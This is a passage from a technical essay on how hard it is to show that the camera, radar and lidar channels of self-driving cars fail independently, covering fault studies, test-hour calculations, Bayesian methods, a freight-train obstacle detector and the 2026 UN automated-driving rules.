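If both channels instead miss together in 9% of encounters in the rain, c for all encounters rises from 50 to about 76. Most of the overall dependence in this example comes from rain making both channels worse, rather than from any further link between them. A study that reports only each channel's miss rate in each kind of weather can therefore still be useful, if the frequency of each kind of weather is known. But quoting the c of 1.5 for rain as the value for the whole car would be misleading.

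### Faults that reach several sensors

The fault taxonomy by Possenti and colleagues has a separate category, "synergistic" faults, for different causes that act together. They found that few studies had examined concurrent faults and that nobody had catalogued them systematically.

Their review brings together weaknesses that researchers had mostly studied one sensor at a time. Raindrops can block a camera lens, mud and ice can cover a lidar's window, and water or dust on a radar's cover weakens its signal. Heat can shift the calibration of both lidar and radar, and excessive heat can impair a camera's focusing mechanism. A hot day or a muddy road can thus degrade several sensors through different mechanisms. This supports the argument that physical differences don't remove every common cause, but the review doesn't give frequencies, so we can't use it to estimate how much these causes add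 to c.

The studies that Possenti and colleagues reviewed leave out radar more often than cameras. In one, researchers injected faults into camera and lidar data and used radar as a fault-free reference for diagnosing them. That is a practical way to test a diagnostic system, but it excludes joint camera and radar failures. Other experiments combined camera and lidar faults, including faults with the same environmental cause. Possenti and colleagues also note that public data sets for difficult conditions concentrate on weather and contain few hardware, calibration or software faults. Counting how often both sensors miss an object in such data would therefore cover only some of the causes that can make them fail together on a real road.

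One released software package can add artificial faults to recorded sensor data, with 41 routines for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. The routines have four levels of severity and can produce faults in bursts, which is more realistic than corrupting isolated frames. The published examples use Boreas, a set of recordings with camera, lidar and radar data from the same drives. The examples show how the faults change the data but don't measure how many obstacles a detector then misses.

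Researchers could use this software to simulate dirt on the lens and the radar cover in the same recording and count the obstacles each channel misses. That would measure how often both fail when dirt is present. To calculate a joint miss rate for a car, they would also need to know how often dirt reaches both sensors, which they can't learn from artificial faults. If both channels miss half of all obstacles while dirty, the danger is serious for a fleet whose sensors are dirty for 1% of its driving and much smaller for a fleet that cleans its sensors every hour.

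The simulations by Nascimento and colleagues give no information about c, because they change the final list of obstacles, after the channels have already succeeded or failed. In their review, they also report that fault-injection studies often target a single sensor. Deliberate interference aimed at both sensors can also be a common cause of failure.

### What companies have published

Mobileye's safety argument depends on the joint miss rate, but neither its 2017 paper nor its descriptions of True Redundancy report a measured rate. Waymo's and Tesla's crash records can't be used to calculate it, because neither company's cars now have separate camera and radar channels to compare.

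Another carmaker or supplier may have published a count of how often a particular pair of sensors failed together. The count would apply to other cars only as far as their sensors, software and roads were similar, as the differences between Knight and Leveson's pairs suggest. Mobileye has had cars with both a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel since 2022, so it could probably have counted joint misses from their recordings. That figure would be for cameras against radar and lidar together, and radar without lidar would probably miss more of the same obstacles as the camera.

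## Whether independence can be shown with less testing than it saves

Counting joint misses in cars like Mobileye's would give a value of c for those cars, if the count covered enough driving. Independent channels save testing because each one only has to meet a modest target. That saving disappears if showing that the channels are independent takes as much driving as testing the pair directly.

### Why proving a low correlation takes as long as the direct test

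Gottschalk and colleagues worked out how much data the proof needs. If the tolerated joint miss rate is p_tol, each of two independent channels may miss at a rate of p = √p_tol, and the correlation ρ must be no larger than about p. A correlation measured from N pairs of observations scatters around the true value with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. Even if the true correlation is zero and the measured one comes out at exactly zero, ruling out correlations above p requires

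z / √N ≤ p, and therefore N ≥ z² / p² = z² / p_tol

where the constant z depends on the confidence level. At 95% confidence, z² is 3.84, or 2.7 if the test only has to rule out correlations that are too high. With a tolerated rate of 10^-9 per hour and one observation an hour, that is between 2.7 and 3.8 billion hours, while the direct test takes three billion. Testing each channel separately would take only about 95,000 hours. The proof of independence would be some 30,000 to 40,000 times longer than the tests it is supposed to justify.

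The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is rough here because independent channels would miss together only three or four times in the whole test. A simpler calculation gives the same answer. Suppose engineers collect every obstacle that the camera misses on the road and check whether the radar missed it too. To show that the radar misses no more than a fraction f of them, they need about 3/f camera misses with no radar misses among them. The camera misses an obstacle once every 1/p hours, so the collection takes 3/(pf) hours, where pf is the joint miss rate.

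Accepting a higher c doesn't shorten the test either, because each channel then has to be better.

| Ceiling on c | Hours per camera miss | Share of them the radar may miss | Camera misses needed | Hours of driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 95,000 | 3 billion |
| 100 | 320,000 | 1 in 3,200 | 9,500 | 3 billion |
| 10,000 | 3.2 million | 1 in 320 | 950 | 3 billion |

Checking the radar only where the camera missed something saves labour, since nobody has to review the rest of the radar's output, but it doesn't reduce the amount of driving needed. To drive less, a team has to encounter hard cases more often than they occur on the road, or rely on an untested assumption.

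### Testing each condition separately

Heavy rain may cause most joint misses but make up only 1% of driving. A team could drive mainly in heavy rain, measure the joint miss rate there, and multiply it by 0.01 to get heavy rain's contribution to the overall rate.

Dry weather, the other 99% of driving hours, requires most of the testing. Suppose the team splits the tolerated 10^-9 equally between dry weather and heavy rain. The joint miss rate must then be below 5 × 10^-8 per hour of rain, which takes 60 million hours to show, and below about 5 × 10^-10 per hour of dry weather, which takes six billion. Testing the two conditions separately therefore doubles the driving. It saves driving only if the team also assumes that the channels fail independently within each condition, so that it can test each channel on its own.

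| Assumption | Hours in dry weather | Hours in heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 billion | 60 million |
| Independent failures in dry weather | 130,000 | 60 million |
| Independent failures in each condition | 130,000 | 13,000 |

Conditional independence can hold even when rain makes both channels worse, but it can fail if a condition contains hard cases that nobody has separated out. Suppose the car encounters a roll of dark carpet in its lane once in 10,000 dry hours, and each channel independently misses it one time in ten. The carpet adds only 10^-5 per hour to each channel's miss rate, so both can still pass their tests, which allow 2.2 × 10^-5. But both miss it together once in a million dry hours, 2,000 times the rate allowed in dry weather.

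Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) describe a method of this kind in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a paper from the Technical University of Munich and Audi. Engineers measure on a proving ground how rain, temperature and light affect a sensor's performance, then combine the results with how often each condition occurs. Berk and colleagues point out that the engineers must already know which influences matter and be able to measure them, and that the method can handle interactions between them only to a limited extent. These interactions may be the main problem for a camera and a radar. Rain at night on a dirty lens could reduce performance much more than the separate effects of rain, darkness and dirt would suggest.

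### Staging the hard cases

A team can stage a rare situation on a test track as often as it likes. In the earlier invented example, one dangerous encounter in 1,000 involved a crossing trailer. Meeting 3,000 such trailers on the road would take three million dangerous encounters, but the team could stage 3,000 crossings. If the channels never miss together in those crossings, the joint miss rate for crossing trailers is below one in 1,000, and these trailers add less than one joint miss per million dangerous encounters.

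The last step depends on how common crossing trailers are. If they account for one encounter in 100 instead of one in 1,000, their possible contribution is ten times larger. The 3,000 runs must also differ from one another, because repeatedly driving past the same white trailer at noon adds little evidence beyond the first run.

The staged cases should also resemble the ones that cars miss on the road. Popov and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own model of crash risk, which takes the duration of hazards from drone recordings of ordinary traffic, because the hazards a perception system misses may be of a different kind and last for a different length of time.

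Simulation removes the limit on the number of runs, but engineers still have to check the simulator, and when Berk and colleagues wrote, no simulation method could validate perception alone. If a simulator generates camera blur and the weakening of the radar echo from two separate random processes, the simulated channels will fail independently because the programmers built it that way. To estimate joint misses, the simulator has to produce both effects from the same simulated storm, and someone has to measure how they occur together in real storms.

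Injected faults, like staged encounters, leave open how often the same situation arises on the road.

### What disagreements between channels reveal

Cars on the road can record every case in which one channel reports an obstacle and the other doesn't. This costs little, requires no staged tests, and covers whatever the fleet encounters. Once someone has removed the false detections, each remaining disagreement is a case where one channel missed a real obstacle.

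The records can't include obstacles that neither channel reported. In the first example of dependence, each channel missed 100 of 10,000 obstacles, including 20 that both missed. A fleet with those channels and a fleet whose channels fail independently would both record the counts in the first three rows below.

| | Independent failures | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels report | 9,820 | 9,820 |
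| Only the camera reports | 80 | 80 |
| Only the radar reports | 80 | 80 |
| Neither reports | 0.65 | 20 |

If the radar and camera failed independently, the number of obstacles missed by both would be 80 × 80 / 9,820, or less than one. Biologists use the same formula to estimate how many animals they failed to catch in two rounds of trapping. But the formula assumes independence, so it can't be used to test for it. The three counts aren't enough to determine the four unknowns (the number of obstacles, the two miss rates and c).

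This also limits systems that check for disagreement while the car drives. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, propose a monitor that compares the object lists from a camera and a lidar within a zone around the car. The zone's size depends on the car's speed and steering. If the lists differ by more than a set threshold, the car switches to a safe response. But when both channels miss a pedestrian, the lists agree, so the monitor could make single misses much less dangerous without reducing joint misses at all. The team has so far tried it only on a model car in a laboratory.

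A third sensor, such as lidar, can find some of the obstacles that both channels missed. If lidar finds 19 of the 20 in the example, the team will calculate a c of about 19, which is close to the truth. But if all 20 were in heavy rain, and the rain also makes lidar miss half of them, lidar finds ten and the team calculates a c of about 12. A reference that shares a cause of failure with the two channels therefore makes them look more independent than they are. Obstacles that all three sensors missed also remain unseen, so the team still has to assume how many there are.

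Software that labels a recording afterwards can use later frames, which no sensor on the road can do. If both channels miss an obstacle at 100 metres and one finds it at 40, the software can trace it back through the earlier frames and mark both misses. This works well for late detections but not for an obstacle that neither channel ever detects. A person checking the video may find that obstacle, unless it is too dark in the image. In cars with a driver, hard braking that neither channel's detections explain is another useful sign of a joint miss. None of these references is complete, but they have different gaps, so a team that uses several should find more joint misses than it would with any one.

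### Estimating miss rates without knowing what was there

Berk and colleagues go a step further and estimate each sensor's error rates without any reference. They treat the presence of an obstacle as a hidden variable. At each moment, a given zone around the car either contains an obstacle or doesn't, and each sensor either reports one or doesn't. With n sensors there are 2^n possible combinations of reports. The method looks for the values of three things that best explain how often each combination occurs:

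- how often the zone contains an obstacle;
- how often each sensor reports an obstacle that is there;
- how often each sensor reports one that isn't.

Sensors' error rates can be estimated from how often the sensors agree with one another. If two of three sensors nearly always agree against the third, for example, the third is probably the one making the errors. A numerical experiment tested the method on invented sensors, so its estimates could be compared with known error rates. A carmaker could apply it, without labeling anything, to data from customers' cars, which cover far more situations than a test fleet does.

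Berk and colleagues say several times that the method finds the correct rates only if its model of the dependence between sensors is adequate, and they list measuring that dependence as an unsolved problem. It is difficult because there are too many unknowns. Three sensors give eight combinations of outputs, whose frequencies must add up to one, so the data provide seven independent numbers. The obstacle frequency and two error rates for each sensor already make seven unknowns, so an estimate of dependence has to come from a prior assumption or from more sensors. With only a camera and a radar, there are three numbers for five unknowns. If the model assumes independence when the sensors tend to miss the same obstacles, it will count many of the joint misses as empty road.

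In the same paper, Berk and colleagues calculate that for a two-of-three vote with a target of 10^-9 errors per hour, each sensor may make about 1.5 × 10^-3 errors per hour if the sensors are independent. They estimate that testing this would take around 1,000 hours. With a correlation of ρ = 0.01 in their formula, the allowed error rate falls to about 3.4 × 10^-8 per hour, and showing that a sensor meets it would take about 90 million hours of testing without a failure.

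Part of the saving in the independent case also comes from treating every half-second as a separate trial. Treating each hour as one trial would lower the allowed rate from 1.5 × 10^-3 to 1.8 × 10^-5 and make the test about 85 times longer. Berk and colleagues say independence is open to question, but they expect sensors with different physical principles to be only weakly dependent. That is plausible, but the example shows that the dependence has to be very weak.

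### Looking for common causes on paper

Engineers can also examine the design for anything that could make both channels fail. ISO 26262 gives each safety requirement a level from A to D, with D the strictest. When engineers split a level D requirement between two channels and develop each to level B, they have to show that the channels are sufficiently independent. They do this with a *dependent-failure analysis*, looking for common causes of failure and for failures in one channel that could spread to the other. For each one, they change the design, add a way to detect the failure, or argue that it is too unlikely to matter.

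This is a good way to find a shared power supply, but it produces a list of causes and countermeasures, not a value of c. The levels prescribe how carefully engineers must work, so the joint miss rate of two level B channels isn't necessarily the product of their separate rates.

An ordinary miss may not involve a fault, and ISO 26262 doesn't cover such misses. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, improve the system's response to them, and search for unknown ones. That search should include conditions that trigger misses in both channels. But Aslam and colleagues argue that both standards assume a complete specification to test against, which perception software that learns from examples doesn't have.

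To turn such an analysis into a number, engineers can use the β-factor, the share of failures with a common cause. With equal miss rates, the joint miss rate is

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose p is 10^-5 per hour and engineers estimate that 1% of misses have a common cause (β = 0.01), with 0.6% from heavy rain, 0.3% from the mounting and 0.1% from a shared clock. The joint miss rate is then about 10^-7 per hour. Separate clocks and a stiffer mounting reduce β to 0.006 and the joint rate to about 6 × 10^-8, which is still 60 times a target of 10^-9. To reach the target, β would have to fall to about 0.00009, but the values Littlewood cites for redundant hardware start at 0.07. Showing from road data that β is as low as 0.00009 would again take about three billion hours.

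The other numbers in these calculations may also be poor. Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, found that carmakers rarely publish their test data. One often-used failure probability for radar dates from a 1954 publication, and the source of the matching camera and lidar figures describes them as arbitrary. The paper derives its own rate, 0.114 failures per hour, from a camera and lidar system that was 99.16% accurate over 8,000 frames, or 267 seconds. Its formula treats 99.16% as the chance of running for all 267 seconds without an error. If it is instead the share of correct frames, about 67 frames were wrong, which is roughly 900 an hour.

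### Obstacle detection on freight trains

Railway engineers have made a complete argument of this kind, with a numerical result. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) analyses a driverless freight train that travels at up to 120 kilometres an hour and detects obstacles with cameras alone. The target is fewer than one missed obstacle in ten million hours.

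The basic unit is a module with two channels, each with its own camera, processor and power supply. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. Three modules run in parallel, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track, so the system misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

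| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One channel misses an obstacle | Assumed from published error rates | 4% |
| Both channels of a module miss it | 0.04² | 0.16% |
| All three modules miss it | 0.0016³ | 4.1 × 10^-9 |
| Misses per hour, with two obstacles a day | 4.1 × 10^-9 × 2/24 | 3.4 × 10^-10 |

The result is about 300 times better than the target, although each channel misses one obstacle in 25. (The two a day include moments when the images are degraded.) The result depends on independence both within each module and between modules. If 1% of the obstacles that any one module misses were also missed by the other two, the train would overlook an obstacle about once in 750,000 hours, 13 times as often as the target allows.

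Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for independence within a module. For each test image, an algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each channel's result. A χ² test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the engineers retrain or redesign the network. If not, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels' misses are independent and multiply their probabilities.

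That conclusion doesn't follow. Two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss a dark object at dusk, when all the pixels carry little information. A test that finds no relationship is evidence that none exists only if it had enough data to detect one. Fog, snow and sandstorms can also make the channels fail together, but the analysis sets this aside by assuming that at least one camera will recognise the bad conditions and stop the train. It also assumes that the modules are independent, on the grounds that engineers would train them differently and use different image software.

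Their example also shows when independence is easy to test. With miss rates of 4%, the formula from Gottschalk and colleagues requires only about 2,400 obstacle images to show that ρ is no higher than 0.04. The whole system could even be tested directly, without assuming that the modules fail independently. At two obstacles a day, the target allows one miss in about 830,000 obstacles, so 2.5 million independent images without a joint miss would be enough. A car has a stricter target. It also can't rely on stopping whenever one module signals a possible obstacle, as a freight train can, because on a motorway it may be hit from behind.

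### Starting from what engineers already believe

Engineers usually know something about the car before the test. All these calculations ignore that knowledge, but a Bayesian calculation can include it. It can also give a more useful result, the probability that a sensor that passed the test meets its target. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) point out in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* that passing a test at 95% confidence doesn't mean a sensor has a 95% chance of meeting its target. If only one sensor in five is good enough, and a good one passes half the time, nearly 30% of the sensors that pass will be too unreliable.

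Choosing the starting belief, or prior, is difficult because an optimistic one can make almost any car look safe. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) uses *conservative Bayesian inference* to avoid this. The engineers state only a limited belief that they can defend, rather than a full probability distribution, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution that fits it.

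Suppose someone is 90% confident that the car's failure rate is no more than 10^-10 per hour, and wants to be 95% confident that it is below 10^-9. In the worst case that fits this belief, the rate is exactly 10^-10 with 90% probability and just above 10^-9 with 10% probability. Driving without a failure gradually makes the higher rate less likely.

| Confidence before the test | Failure-free hours needed for 95% |
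|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 billion |
| 80% | 1.7 billion |
| 90% | 830 million |
| 94% | 210 million |

The method therefore saves a lot of driving only if the engineers were already nearly sure. Most of the evidence has to come from something other than driving, and for a car with two channels that may be the argument that c is low. Conservative Bayesian inference keeps the engineers from overstating what follows from their belief, but it doesn't show whether that belief is correct.

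According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the method could make the amount of testing feasible when prior confidence is high, but frequent software updates may make it infeasible again. Another problem is that misses cluster in time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for this by treating the chance of a failure immediately after another failure as a second unknown. But that models dependence over time within one system, so it doesn't replace a measurement of dependence between channels.

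### A second channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply two small numbers without assuming that the channels fail independently. Their channel A is a conventional system that probably contains faults. Channel B is so simple, and its engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails. When either channel can bring the system to a safe state,

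P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect)

A and B can't fail together if B is perfect, and if it isn't, the calculation assumes the worst, that B fails every time A does. The second factor is the probability that B is imperfect. Multiplying by it is justified because whether B is perfect is settled when its design is finished and doesn't depend on which danger the car meets.

For a car, A could be the camera channel and B a small program that brakes when the radar detects something solid ahead. If the camera misses one danger in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that the program contains a fault, both fail in at most one danger in a million, and we can calculate this limit without knowing c. But the 1% is uncertainty about a single design. If the program does contain a fault, every car in the fleet has it, and the joint rate could be as high as one in 10,000.

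The harder problem is that a proof about the radar's software doesn't cover the radar itself. Engineers may be able to prove that the software always brakes for an echo above a certain strength, much as Bansal and colleagues proved what their lidar checker would detect, but they can't prove that every obstacle returns such an echo. If one danger in 1,000 doesn't, perfect software won't help there, and the camera may miss the same dangers. The argument can remove the need to assume independence between two pieces of software, but not between two sensors.

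An assessor's beliefs about the two factors won't be independent, a problem that Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues examine in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. Suppose an assessor thinks the company is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful company would have a camera that misses one danger in 100,000 and a 0.1% chance of a fault in the program. For a careless one, the figures would be one in 1,000 and 1.9%. Multiplying the averages gives about 5 × 10^-6, but averaging the products gives 9.5 × 10^-6, nearly twice as much. This error is small compared with those from assuming independent misses, so the argument is still attractive wherever a fault-free program is believable.

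### What regulators asked for in 2026

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and its manufacturer must show that it poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system and must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible.

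The requirements in WAM's account include neither a minimum number of sensor types nor a limit on how often two channels may fail together. A manufacturer that relies on multiplying miss rates would still have to justify doing so as part of its evidence, and the requirement that simulators be credible should apply to one that assumes independence. The human benchmark is much less strict than 10^-9 deaths per hour, so a fleet of Waymo's size could test directly whether it meets the benchmark, though only after release.

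Countries adopted identical rules under two agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that parties to a 1958 agreement voted for them unanimously. Under that agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada don't belong to it and supported the rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. An official of the forum expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, but WAM reported that they would take effect within about a month.

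Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's own mandatory national standards will set more detailed technical requirements for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions. 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, adds that the standard has been drafted, is awaiting approval and will include standardised test scenarios. If every manufacturer has to pass the same scenarios, regulators could compare cars more easily, but engineers might improve both channels on those scenarios and leave their shared weaknesses elsewhere unfixed.

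The UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor their cars' performance continuously after release and to equip them with a recorder for safety-relevant data. If the recorder stores each channel's list of obstacles before the car combines them, investigators could look up after a crash which channel missed an obstacle, as they could in Tempe but not in Williston. If it stores only the combined list, even a very large fleet will produce no data on c.
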